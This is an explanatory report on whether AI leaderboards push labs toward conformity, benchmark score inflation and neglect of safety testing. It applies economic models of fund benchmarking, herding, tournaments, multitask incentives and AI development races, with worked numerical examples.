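# Leaderboard rank as an incentive for AI labs: conformity, score gaming and the effect on safety

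## What the question is: rankings, benchmarks and closet indexing

An AI benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which testers score AI models, and a leaderboard is a public table that orders the models by score. Leaderboards are one of the main ways outsiders compare frontier labs, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that consumers, investors and technology companies all treat such rankings as a credible sign of a model's quality.

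A lab whose reputation depends on its leaderboard rank has reason to watch its rivals as closely as its own work. Fund managers have long been in a similar position because clients compare them with a stock index. Some respond by quietly holding almost the same shares as the index, a practice known as closet indexing. This report examines whether leaderboards similarly lead AI labs to optimize for the same benchmarks and imitate one another, and whether safety goals unrelated to rank suffer as a result.

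### How a model gets its rank

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses "benchmark" to mean a dataset paired with a scoring metric. In HLE-Diamond, a hard exam across many disciplines, the dataset is 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. The metric is the share of questions a model answers correctly on its first attempt, as checked by a second model.

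One benchmark covers little of what a general-purpose model can do, so testers combine several into a composite index. The testing firm Artificial Analysis describes its Intelligence Index in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). HLE-Diamond counts for 10% of the index. The firm changes the weights between versions. GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks, had the largest weight, 20%, in the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) described in June, but version 5.0.1 omits it. Neither version includes a test devoted to safety. The closest elements in version 5.0.1 are a 5% weight for a low rate of wrong guesses and an office-automation test that gives no credit for a task in which the model breaks a rule.

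Arena, the platform formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks models by votes instead. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site reveals the names only afterwards and, according to Arena's *FAQ*, ignores any vote that comes after that. From all the votes Arena then estimates one rating per model, using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

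P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is A's rating minus B's. Arena picks the ratings that make the votes it received most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The 400 is a convention from chess ratings. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that it makes a gap of 400 points correspond to odds of about ten to one. Arena at first used Elo, the chess rating system. LMSYS, the research group that launched the site, gave two reasons for switching in *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits players who improve, but most models don't change, and Arena has the full history of votes to work with.

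The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) posted on 22 November is based on 9,241,799 votes and covers 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon in second place and 34 more than Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 in fifteenth. By the formula, the leader should win about 51% of its meetings with the runner-up and about 55% with the fifteenth model. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model 222 points behind, should still win roughly 22% of the votes against the leader. These conversions are approximate because Arena also adjusts its ratings for the style of the answers. The margins were similarly thin in March, when Hays and colleagues reported that the top model beat the twentieth 58% of the time.

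A plain list of ranks doesn't show any of this. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, the best and worst places a model could hold given the statistical uncertainty in all the models' ratings, and treats models with overlapping spreads as tied. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to be ranked, and labs may first test several unreleased variants in private. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations, and the labs it ranks are among its customers.

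These ratings are purely relative. As Hays and colleagues point out, adding the same number to every rating leaves every predicted vote unchanged. If all the labs improved their newest models by an equal amount, those models would pull away from older ones still on the list, but the gaps between the new models would stay the same.

### What closet indexing is

An actively managed fund charges its clients for choosing investments. Its market benchmark is an index portfolio, such as the S&P 500, that the clients could have bought cheaply instead, and the manager's job is to beat it. Petajisto (2013), in *Active Share and Mutual Fund Performance*, describes closet indexing as staying close to the index while claiming to be an active manager, and usually charging like one. The measure that he uses to detect it is Active Share, the percentage of a fund's portfolio that differs from the market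 benchmark:

Active Share = ½ × Σ |fund's weight in asset i − index's weight in asset i|

If an index holds four shares at weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and a fund holds the same four at 45, 30, 17 and 8%, the weights differ by 5, 0, 3 and 2 percentage points. These differences add up to 10, and half of that gives an Active Share of 5%. The formula halves the sum because each extra dollar in one share is a dollar missing from another, so the sum counts it twice. The other 95% of the fund matches the index. If the fund charges 1% of assets a year, its clients pay 20% a year on the part the manager chose.

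Petajisto generally draws the line for closet indexing at an Active Share of 60%. He reasons that about half of an index, by value, will do worse than the index as a whole, so a manager whose Active Share is below 50% must own some shares that he does not expect to beat it. He holds them to avoid falling far behind. Fidelity Magellan, once the largest mutual fund in the United States, had an Active Share of over 90% under Peter Lynch. After Robert Stansky took over in 1996, the figure fell to 40% within two years and later settled at 33–35%. Stansky denied that the fund was a closet indexer, but for ten years it trailed the S&P 500 by about 1% a year, roughly the amount of its fees. By Petajisto's count, closet indexers held about a third of US mutual fund assets at the end of 2009.

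Active Share describes what a fund owns. A second measure, tracking error, is the standard deviation of the difference between the fund's return and the index's. A fund can score high on one and low on the other. Petajisto gives the hypothetical example of a fund that buys one company in each of fifty industries, which have twenty companies each, while keeping every industry's weight the same as in the index. Its Active Share is about 95%, but its tracking error is low because most of the individual bets cancel out.

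### Two meanings of "benchmark"

A benchmark is a portfolio in finance but a test in AI, so funds and labs are less alike than the shared word suggests. Benchmark hugging means staying close to the benchmark, or to rivals, for fear of visibly falling behind. For a fund, the two are nearly the same, because a broad stock index is roughly what investors as a group already own. A lab faces two separate temptations: to steer its training towards whatever the test measures, and to build the same products as its rivals, with the same strengths and on the same schedule. Two labs might prepare for the same test in different ways and end up with quite different models, and a lab might copy a rival's feature that no test covers.

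A larger difference is that a fund can track its index by buying the shares in it, which takes no talent for picking shares. The Vanguard 500 Index Fund did this in 2009, with an Active Share of practically zero and annual expenses of 0.12%. A lab that wants the top score has to train a model that earns it, or at least appears to. The index return is also close to an average, while first place on a leaderboard is a maximum. A nervous fund manager can therefore stay in the middle of the pack with very little effort, but a nervous lab has to chase the leader, which may take all the effort it has. If labs do hug their benchmarks, they will probably not do it by working less, so low effort is the wrong sign to look for.

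The motive for conforming might carry over from finance to AI labs. A fund manager who does badly in the same way as everyone else is in less danger than one who does badly alone, and the head of a lab could reason the same way.

### Relative and absolute goals

Suppose lab A's model has a rating of 1,520 and lab B's has 1,500, and each lab spends 1,000 hours testing a new model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before releasing it. Both then cut the testing to 500 hours and use the time saved to make the model more capable. If this raises both ratings equally, A is still first, with a 20-point lead and about 53% of the votes between the two, but both labs' models are less safe.

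Whether either lab has broken a rule depends on how the rule is worded. Both labs still meet a relative standard such as "Test at least as much as your rival", as they did before the cut. But they now fail an absolute safety goal, meaning one that does not depend on what other labs do, such as "Test for 1,000 hours".

The economist Thomas Schelling described a choice with the same structure in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). Professional hockey players went without helmets even after a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, partly because many of them believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. According to the Taipei Times (2005), a player who takes off his helmet helps his team to win, perhaps because he sees and hears a little better, but accepts a higher risk of injury. Once the others do the same, they all face that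 risk without any advantage, so players who choose to skate without helmets may still want a rule that makes everyone wear one. The labs' case is worse in one respect, because much of the harm from a badly tested model would fall on people outside the lab, whereas a hockey player risks his own head. Labs therefore have less reason to ask for a rule.

Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, argues that wasteful arms races in consumer spending arise because people care about relative position more in some domains than in others. If the same applies to AI labs, the problem would come more from ranking them on capability but not safety than from ranking itself.

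### Four claims to test

The worry about leaderboards combines four claims that could be true or false separately.

Everything else depends on the claim that a higher rank brings a lab money, customers, staff or attention beyond what the quality of its model would have brought anyway. If the first-place model beat the second in only 51% of comparisons but drew far more business, the rank itself would be the likely cause. Evidence that buyers choose on price or on their own trials, or that investors don't react when the order at the top changes, would count against the claim. Buyers do have reason to look beyond rank. On Arena's November table, Gemini 3.8 Flash was four points below Claude Fable 5.1 but cost about one cent per task, compared with 46 cents for Claude Fable 5.1.

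The next claim is that labs respond with score inflation, which means raising a benchmark score without a matching gain in general ability. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) lists several methods. Test questions can leak into the training data. A lab can also train on the test task, which means using what it knows about an exam to prepare the model without showing it the questions. On Arena, a lab can test many variants privately and release only the best scorer, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines. Evidence against inflation would include scores that hold up on questions no lab could have seen, or a ranking of models that stays the same on a different test. A lab has not inflated its score if it works on coding because coding benchmarks exist and its model then writes better code.

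The claim that labs grow alike is harder to define, because their models can converge in level (how high they score overall) or in profile (what they are relatively good and bad at). *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) treats a model's capabilities as a list of numbers and compares two models by the cosine of the angle between their lists. A model that scores 80 in mathematics and 40 in coding has the same profile as one that scores 40 and 20 (the cosine is 1), though its level is twice as high. A model that scores 40 in mathematics and 80 in coding has the same average as the first, but the cosine between them is only 0.8. Overall scores at the top of Arena are bunching together, which shows convergence in level. This does not establish convergence in profile, just as a low tracking error does not prove that a fund owns the index. Lasting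 differences in what each lab's models do best would count against the claim, even if their overall scores were close. If profiles did converge, leaderboards would be only one possible cause, since the labs also read the same research and hire from one another.

The last claim is that competing for rank undermines absolute safety goals. This could happen through neglect, as labs shift effort towards whatever the leaderboards measure, or through racing, where a lab knowingly accepts a danger in order to release sooner. A lab that kept to a fixed standard after a rival overtook it, or that gave up first place to finish its tests, would be evidence against the claim. Better scores on safety benchmarks would be much weaker evidence. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and found that model rankings on tests of the same safety concept were often only weakly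 correlated. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a widely used test of social bias, matched those on reasoning tests more closely than those on other bias tests, so a lab whose score on it goes up may only have built a model that reasons better. Labs' behaviour is better evidence, including how long they test, what they delay, and which promises they keep once a competitor has moved ahead.

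## Economic theory: when being ranked makes people conform, gamble or neglect other goals

Most economic theory about relative evaluation concerns employees and fund managers. In some models, people who are compared with one another conform, while in others they gamble or neglect goals that aren't measured. Their response depends largely on where in the ranking the rewards and penalties fall and on what evaluators can see.

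### Why anyone judges by comparison

Comparing performance filters out the luck that everyone shares. A fund that loses 10% in a year may have a bad manager, or the market may have been bad. If the index also fell by 10%, the market is the more likely cause, as the economist Natalia Kovrijnykh explained to Institutional Investor, a finance magazine.

Kashyap, Kovrijnykh and colleagues (2023), in *Is There Too Much Benchmarking in Asset Management?*, built a model on this idea. The investors in it cannot see what their manager does. He can raise the fund's return by, for example, lending out its shares for a fee, but this costs him effort and the gain is uncertain. If his pay depends only on the fund's return, a bad market can wipe out his reward, so he does less of this work. Tying his pay partly to the index protects him. Kashyap, Kovrijnykh and Pavlova (2024), in *Designing ESG Benchmarks*,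 write such a contract as

pay = a × R + b × (R − R_index) + c

where R is the fund's return, a is the reward for return as such, b is the reward for beating the index, and c is a fixed fee. Suppose a is $1,000 and b is $4,000 per percentage point. A manager who loses 10% while the index stands still forfeits $50,000. If the index also drops 10%, he forfeits only $10,000.

The same reasoning supports leaderboards. When better chips or a newly published method raise every lab's scores, a lab's rank is better evidence of its skill than the improvement in its own score.

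Economists disagree about how far the argument goes. The survey *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) contrasts two models of managers whose pay depends on a market benchmark. Maug and Naik (1996) assume a single risky asset and find that a contract tied to the benchmark is the best an employer can offer when he can't observe effort or skill, though the manager still leans towards the benchmark's portfolio more than he would with his own money. Admati and Pfleiderer (1997) allow several risky assets and find that the case for the usual contracts fails, because a return measured against the benchmark no longer captures everything the manager knew. A lab chooses among many capabilities to work on, so its situation looks more like the one with several assets.

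### Conformity: why a shared mistake is safer

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that a manager who worries about his reputation may copy someone else's decision and ignore good information of his own. In its game, two managers, here called Ann and Ben, consider the same investment. Each is either "smart" or "dumb", and nobody knows which, including the managers. Each receives a private signal, good or bad, that carries information about the investment only if the manager is smart.

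The result depends on the assumption that two smart managers see the same signal, so if one is misled, the other is too. Dumb managers' errors are unrelated. Ann decides first and follows her signal. Ben sees her decision, infers her signal, and then chooses. Later everyone learns whether the investment paid off, and employers revise their opinions of both managers.

Some illustrative numbers show how the revision works. Let half of all managers be smart, let the investment have an even chance of paying off, and let a smart manager's signal be right 80% of the time. If employers believe that both managers acted on their signals, Bayes' rule gives the following:

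| What happened | Chance that Ben is smart |
|---|---|
| Both were right | 65% |
| Ben was right, Ann was wrong | 53% |
| Both were wrong | 46% |
| Ben was wrong, Ann was right | 13% |

A lone failure does so much damage because two smart managers never disagree. Once Ann and Ben disagree, at least one of them must be dumb, and the outcome suggests that it is Ben.

Now suppose that Ann has invested and Ben's signal is bad. The two signals cancel out, so he gives the investment an even chance. If he follows his own signal, he will end up alone, either right or wrong, with an average reputation of 33%. If he copies Ann, the average is about 56%, so he copies her. Employers who understand his position will learn nothing from his choice, so his reputation will stay at the original 50%, which is still better than 33%. Any managers who come after Ben face the same calculation and also copy, even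 if nearly all of them have bad signals. *The Price Impact of Institutional Herding* (Dasgupta, Prat and Verardo, 2010) quotes a 2001 speech in which Jean-Claude Trichet, then governor of the Bank of France, described this attitude among some in the markets, who had decided it was "better to be wrong along with everybody else".

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding depended on smart managers making the same mistakes. If smart managers made their mistakes independently, Ben's expected reputation in this example would be 45% whichever choice he made, and he would have no reason to copy. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment published under the same title, showed that this tie occurs only because the example uses even odds. If the investment has a 60% chance of paying off, Ben can expect 48% from copying Ann and 42% from contradicting her, even with independent errors. In a long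 enough line of managers, herding becomes certain. Managers can therefore have a reason to copy even without shared errors, if outsiders judge ability by results and one choice already looks more likely to succeed.

A manager with private evidence of his own talent may not follow the herd, because he shows that talent by dissenting. Under Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula for the case of shared errors, Ben will dissent if he privately puts his chance of being smart above two-thirds. The result is still inefficient, because some managers without such evidence then contradict their predecessors just to look confident.

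For labs, this predicts conformity in large, visible choices, such as which kind of model to build or which training method to use. Conformity should be strongest where outsiders can't judge a lab's ability directly and where labs that fail together can blame a shared cause, for instance that the method stopped working for everyone. A lab with a long record of success risks less by differing. Funding may also matter. In the model of Dasgupta and colleagues, fund managers care about profit and reputation, while traders using their own firm's money care only about profit. After a run of purchases, the fund managers either buy or stay out, while the other traders either sell or stay out. By analogy, a lab funded by its owner's profits should find it easier to diverge than one that has to keep raising money from investors.

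Bikhchandani and Sharma also describe people who have no employer to impress but copy others because other people's choices are evidence about which option is right. Once the predecessors who invested outnumber those who declined by two, the next person should invest regardless of his own private signal, and so should everyone after him. If each private signal is right 55% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice in about 43% of cases, only slightly better than the 45% error rate of people deciding alone. Labs that become more alike might therefore be learning from each other rather than protecting their reputations.

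### Gambling: 20 points behind and 20 points ahead

Nobody in these herding models gets a prize for coming first. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied contests in which someone does. Two workers each produce an output equal to their skill plus luck. The one with the higher output receives W₁ and the other receives W₂, however narrow the margin. Each worker invests in skill until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

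C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

The left side is the cost of an extra unit of skill, and the right side is the gap between the prizes multiplied by g(0), which is how much that extra unit raises a worker's chance of beating an equal. If luck has a standard deviation of 10 points for each worker, an extra point of skill raises that chance by about 2.8 percentage points. If the standard deviation is 30, it raises the chance by only 0.9 percentage points. A contest that depends more on luck therefore needs a larger gap between the prizes to produce the same effort.

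Lazear and Rosen's main finding is that paying workers by rank, as in a tournament, brings out exactly as much effort as paying for each unit of output, if workers don't mind risk and the employer sets the right gap between the winner's and loser's pay. It also saves the employer the cost of measuring output precisely. Comparing each worker with a fixed standard would work equally well. Lazear and Rosen use the model to explain why a vice-president's pay may triple on the day of promotion to president. The person's ability doesn't change that day, but the prospect of the higher salary motivates everyone lower down.

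If an employer sets too wide a gap in rewards between ranks, workers invest too much, and rivals with a narrower gap can hire them away. On a leaderboard, though, nobody sets the gap. Customers and investors who favour a top-ranked model decide separately, and no comparable force brings their combined reward back to a sensible size.

The model also rules out gambling by assumption. In a footnote to the 1981 paper, Lazear and Rosen state that workers cannot choose how widely their results vary, and in their 1979 draft they leave the case where workers can choose for later. When contestants can choose, a prize for first place changes how much variation they prefer.

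Suppose a lab expects its next model to score 20 points below the leader, a small gap on Arena's scale. The leader's score is known, and the lab's follows a bell curve. With a familiar approach that has a standard deviation of 10 points, the lab must score two standard deviations above its expectation to take first place, which has about a 2% chance. An untried approach with the same expected score but a standard deviation of 30 points raises that chance to about 25%. If the lab benefits only from first place, it should gamble on the untried approach, even if that approach produces a worse model on average. For example, if the untried approach lowers the expected score by another 10 points, the lab's chance of winning is still 16%, compared with 2% for the familiar one.

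Suppose instead that a lab expects to finish 20 points above a cut-off, and its investors will replace the head of the lab if it finishes below. The chance of that is 2% with the familiar approach, which has a standard deviation of 10, and 25% with an untried one, which has a standard deviation of 30. The head of the lab should therefore choose the familiar approach, and might turn down the untried one even if it were expected to produce a better model.

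A lab that leads a rival by 20 points has a reason to copy that rival as well as to be careful, because variation in the gap between them could lose it the lead. Suppose both labs' results have a standard deviation of 30 points. If the results are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of about 42 points, and the leader loses its place 32% of the time. If the leader copies its rival closely enough that their results have a correlation of 0.95, the standard deviation of the gap falls to about 9.5 points and the chance of losing to less than 2%. Fund managers call this standard deviation tracking error. The pursuer gains by doing something the leader isn't doing, because that makes the gap vary more.

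Zwiebel's *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (1995) models both caution and gambling. Most managers in the model may refuse an innovation even when it is better than the industry standard, in the strict sense that it is at least as likely to reach any given level of performance. They may refuse because of how others judge them. Managers who use the standard method share the same luck, so comparing them reveals their ability fairly accurately. An innovator has no comparable peers, so his results are harder to interpret. Pay also drops abruptly when performance is poor, as it does when someone loses his job.

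In the 20-point example, suppose the standard method leaves a standard deviation of 10 in a manager's evaluation. The innovation adds 5 points to his expected result but raises the standard deviation to 30, because there is no one to compare him with. For a manager 20 points above the dismissal line, innovating raises the chance of dismissal from 2% to 20%. A manager 100 points above it is safe either way. For a manager 20 points below it, innovating raises the chance of keeping his job from 2% to 31%. This matches Zwiebel's result that managers of very high and very low ability are more likely to innovate than those in between. Applied to labs, it predicts that those with a respectable position they could still lose will behave most conventionally.

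A recent model suggests that publishing ranks might reduce one source of caution. In *A Theory of Managerial Conservatism Arising From Private Information About Job Performance* (Stratton, 2026), only a manager's current employer sees how well she has done. She gets a small raise after unexpectedly good results and a large pay cut after unexpectedly bad ones, so she avoids risk even if neither she nor the firm is risk-averse. If a public leaderboard let other employers see good results, a successful lab head could use them to bargain for higher pay, and the difference in size between raises and cuts should shrink.

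A lab that gambles on a top score may risk only its own money, for example by trying an unproven training method. The gamble endangers the public if the lab skips safety checks to get its chance of a surprise win.

### Neglect: effort moves to what is measured

A lab that neither copies nor gambles might still spend its time on the wrong things. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while critics feared teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Both could be right, because pay affects how much people work and what they work on.

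Holmstrom and Milgrom's central example is a builder who renovates a house. He spends some of his time on finishing on schedule, which the owner can measure, and the rest on care and good advice, which the owner can't measure. Without care and good advice, the job is worthless. Both kinds of work are equally tiring, and for a flat fee he will willingly work a certain number of hours, say 40, and divide them as the owner asks. If the owner adds a small bonus for speed, each hour the builder moves from care to speed earns him a little more and is no more tiring. He therefore moves them all, and the renovation is finished on time but worthless. They prove that the best contract in this case has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

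So stark a result needs the assumption that the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes for the person doing them. In a more general version, with a worker who is indifferent to risk and does some of both tasks, the best rate of pay for the measured one is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more measured and unmeasured work. C₁₂ is positive if doing more of one task makes the other more burdensome, and negative if it makes the other easier. C₂₂ is how quickly unmeasured work becomes more burdensome as more of it is done. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and the ratio in brackets is 0.5, the best rate is 6, well below the value of the measured work. If the ratio is −0.5 instead, the tasks help each other and the best rate rises to 14. If the ratio is 0.5 but B₂ is 24, the best rate is −2, which would mean fining people for doing well on the test.

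The theory predicts that labs will neglect safety work that competes with capability work for the same staff, chips and weeks before release, and whose quality outsiders can't check. The 1,000 hours of testing in the earlier example would meet both conditions. A safety benchmark helps only if it measures the right thing. A larger reward for rank could encourage other safety work, such as making a model follow instructions reliably, which might improve both its safety and its scores.

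One way to protect the unmeasured work is to weaken the reward for the measured work. Another is to give the two to different people, so that nobody paid for speed is also responsible for care. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers can also replace incentives with rules when performance is hard to assess. They expect a firm to restrict outside activities most for staff whose performance in their main job is hardest to measure. A minimum number of testing hours before any release would be a rule of this kind, although it would not ensure that testers use the hours well.

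The model also depends on one party controlling the contract, such as a homeowner who can offer a flat fee. No single body pays the labs, so nobody can decide to reward rank less. That leaves the willingness to do some of the work without a bonus, which in a lab would mean staff who care about safety for its own sake.

An incentive that leads people to neglect unmeasured tasks can also lead them to inflate their scores, which is a different problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Besides shifting her effort towards the measured task, she made the test scores worthless as a measure.

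### When everyone uses the same index

Unlike the builder's contract, a fund manager's contract affects other managers, because they all buy from the same limited stock of shares. In the model of Kashyap and colleagues, a manager whose pay is tied to an index holds a block of its shares regardless of their price, to protect his pay. With the rates in the example above, the block equals four-fifths of the index portfolio. When many investors write such contracts, their managers buy the same shares, which pushes up prices and reduces future returns. Working to earn extra returns then pays less for everybody, so each contract is a weaker incentive than the investors who wrote it believed.

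Each investor is acting sensibly, since one contract hardly moves prices. A planner setting all the contracts together would choose weaker incentives and less benchmarking, and would save on the costs of managing the funds. The effect could be large. Kashyap and colleagues estimate that over $10 trillion is benchmarked to the S&P 500 alone.

This carries over to AI only in part. A benchmark score has no market price, and one lab's good result does not use up points that another lab needed. But labs do bid for the same researchers and chips, and if customers and investors all rely on one leaderboard, every lab will want the people who know how to raise that score. Those people become expensive, and users learn less from the ranking about the labs' other abilities. The prediction that transfers best is that users may collectively rely on the leaderboard too much, even when each of them is right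 to consult it.

Related models deal with a goal that the benchmark omits. Some investors want their funds to meet environmental, social and governance (ESG) standards. The working-paper version of the benchmarking model, as Institutional Investor reported, shows that an ESG manager ends up with an average ESG score if these investors judge him against an ordinary index such as the S&P 500. The comparison gives him a reason to hold the shares in the index, whatever their environmental record.

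*Designing ESG Benchmarks*, a preliminary paper, proposes building the goal into the benchmark. In its model, each investor gets a private benefit from holding clean companies, and the best benchmark reflects this by giving more weight to the cleaner of two otherwise identical shares. American ESG funds generally keep the ordinary index and exclude the worst polluters. In the model, this leaves too little weight on the cleaner companies and gives no special reward to the cleanest firms in dirty industries, where a reward would probably matter most. The analogous policy in AI would be a capability leaderboard that bars dangerous models but ignores differences in safety among the rest. It would enforce a minimum without giving any lab a reason to exceed it. For an absolute safety goal, a high enough minimum may be sufficient.

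The choice of measure also matters. Kashyap, Kovrijnykh and Pavlova compared 4,950 companies on two climate measures: how far carbon emissions put a company's own business at risk, and how much greenhouse gas it causes per dollar of revenue. The correlation was only 0.36. Electric utilities ranked first for emissions but 27th for risk to their own business. An investor who wanted to protect the climate but chose companies by business risk would hold quite a different portfolio from one based on emissions. An AI safety score could fail in the same way if it measured what embarrasses a lab or annoys its customers but not the harm to outsiders.

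Adding a neglected goal does not always make the original one harder to reach. In *Asset management with an ESG mandate*, Azzone, Barucci and Stocco (2024) study a manager who minimizes tracking error while trying to beat an index by a set amount, then require the portfolio's ESG score to be at least as good as the index's. Under certain conditions, this requirement lowers the portfolio's total risk, because minimizing tracking error controls total risk poorly and the requirement pushes the manager towards less volatile shares. In US data, they found an improvement for managers who aimed to beat the index by up to 4.56%.

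The conditions are demanding. Companies with better ESG scores must have lower expected returns, the manager's target must be modest, and the index must not already offer the best available return for its risk. The required score is also relative to the index, so it would fall if every company in the index became dirtier. Similarly, a standard requiring a lab to test as much as its rival would fall if the rival tested less.

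### Racing: what rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) includes a catastrophe that harms winners and losers alike, which none of the models above does. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's score. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and if it isn't safe, everybody suffers the catastrophe.

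A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins and has no reason to take any risk. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

The chance of disaster depends heavily on what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1. If neither knows either team's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If each knows only its own capability, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/2. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety level averages one-third and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, so the chance of disaster is 20% with a lead of 0.8 and 90% with a lead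 of 0.1. The average over all possible leads is again 67%.

More teams make disaster more likely. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the safety level is μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. Going from two teams to five would raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. A larger μ improves safety because skill then counts for more in the race and corner-cutting for less. With μ = 2, the two uninformed teams would take no risks.

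Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that information increases the danger, but the effect depends on what teams already know. Labs already know a good deal about their own models, so a leaderboard mostly adds knowledge of rivals. At full enmity, this makes no difference to the average risk in the example above. With e = 0.5, the model's equations give a chance of disaster of zero when nobody knows anything, 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when everything is public. Showing labs where their rivals stand could therefore lower the average risk, even though it would raise the risk whenever the race turned out to be close.

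The model treats the race as a single event with one permanent winner. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, let development take many rounds and found that the results depend heavily on how long it takes to win. If a team can achieve supremacy soon, those who ignore safety win, and society is worse off. If supremacy is far off, under some conditions society would benefit from more risk-taking and strict rules for everyone would do harm. First place on a leaderboard changes hands often, and a lab that loses it can try again with its next model. This should make labs less tempted to rush any one release, unless they believe the current round will decide the race.

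## Game-theory models of AI leaderboards

Since 2024, several researchers have modelled competition in AI, with developers or their users as the contestants instead of workers and fund managers. They mostly look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no contestant can gain by changing its own choice alone. They disagree about whether competition makes models more alike, largely because they make different assumptions about what developers want and what they must give up to get it.

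### When overtaking pays

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model score inflation. Each lab in their game has a model with a latent quality θ, meaning its general ability, which the labs know but the leaderboard's designer doesn't. A lab can also put effort e into training that helps only on the benchmark. The model's score rises with both. Rewards such as users and attention depend only on rank, with R₁ for first place, R₂ for second and so on, so a lab's payoff is

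payoff = R(rank) − c(e)

where c(e) is the cost of the effort. Effort has diminishing returns, and each extra unit costs at least as much as the one before. A weaker model also never finds it easier to match a stronger one at a high score than at a low one.

Suppose that no lab makes any effort. The models then stand in order of quality, and the only reason to start is to gain a place. If e_r is the effort that the model in place r needs to pass the one directly above it, nobody games the benchmark as long as

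c(e_r) ≥ R_{r−1} − R_r for every place r below first

In words, overtaking the next model must cost at least as much as the higher place is worth. A lab can't avoid this by jumping several places at once because, under the assumptions above, the jump costs at least as much as all the single overtakings in between combined and earns only the sum of their rewards.

If the condition fails for even one pair of neighbours, the game has no equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove that any equilibrium must rank the models in the right order, because a lab with a stronger model can always regain a place with no more effort than a lab with a weaker model used to take it. In equilibrium, the lab in last place therefore receives the last reward whatever it does, so it should make no effort. The lab above beats it without effort, so it should make none either, and the same reasoning applies all the way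 to the top. The only possible equilibrium is one in which no lab makes any effort, and it fails if even one lab can profit from overtaking another.

For example, suppose that lab A's model scores 70 and lab B's scores 69, that first place is worth $10 million more than second, and that each extra point costs $1 million. B spends slightly more than $1 million to take the lead. A spends a little to retake it, and they keep outspending each other until A has spent $9 million. B would now have to spend more than $10 million to win a $10 million prize, so it spends nothing. But then A has no reason to spend anything either, and once A stops, B can again take first place for just over $1 million. The theorem applies to labs that settle on a definite amount of effort, so it doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which they choose amounts at random.

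A leaderboard is therefore destabilized by a large difference in reward between neighbouring places, relative to the effort needed to overtake. Chen and colleagues blame flat or small differences in some passages, but their theorem implies the opposite. If only first place pays, the runner-up has the strongest incentive to overtake. If the top ten places pay equally, the lab in eleventh does. If rewards decline smoothly, the incentive may be too weak to matter at any rank.

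Overtaking a rival takes the least spending when models' scores are close together. This happens on old tests, where every frontier model scores almost perfectly, and on new ones, where they all score very low. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main danger is endless spending on small advantages, more than a ranking that settles in the wrong order.

The instability also depends on a tiny lead earning the whole reward. Raman and colleagues illustrate this with two labs that care about their win rate and gain the same ability from every unit they invest. If a unit costs 5% of the value of a guaranteed win, their formula implies that no equilibrium exists once a one-unit lead wins more than about 55% of comparisons. Below that figure, neither lab invests. Strongly diminishing returns can restore an equilibrium even when the better model wins more reliably. Luck reduced effort in Lazear and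 Rosen's tournament, and here it also stabilizes the contest.

### Tune-before-test

A leaderboard's designer has little control over the rewards for a high rank, because they come from customers and investors. But the designer can make overtaking harder by giving every model the same training on the benchmark's task before scoring it, which Chen and colleagues call tune-before-test. A lab's own training on the task then adds little to its model's score.

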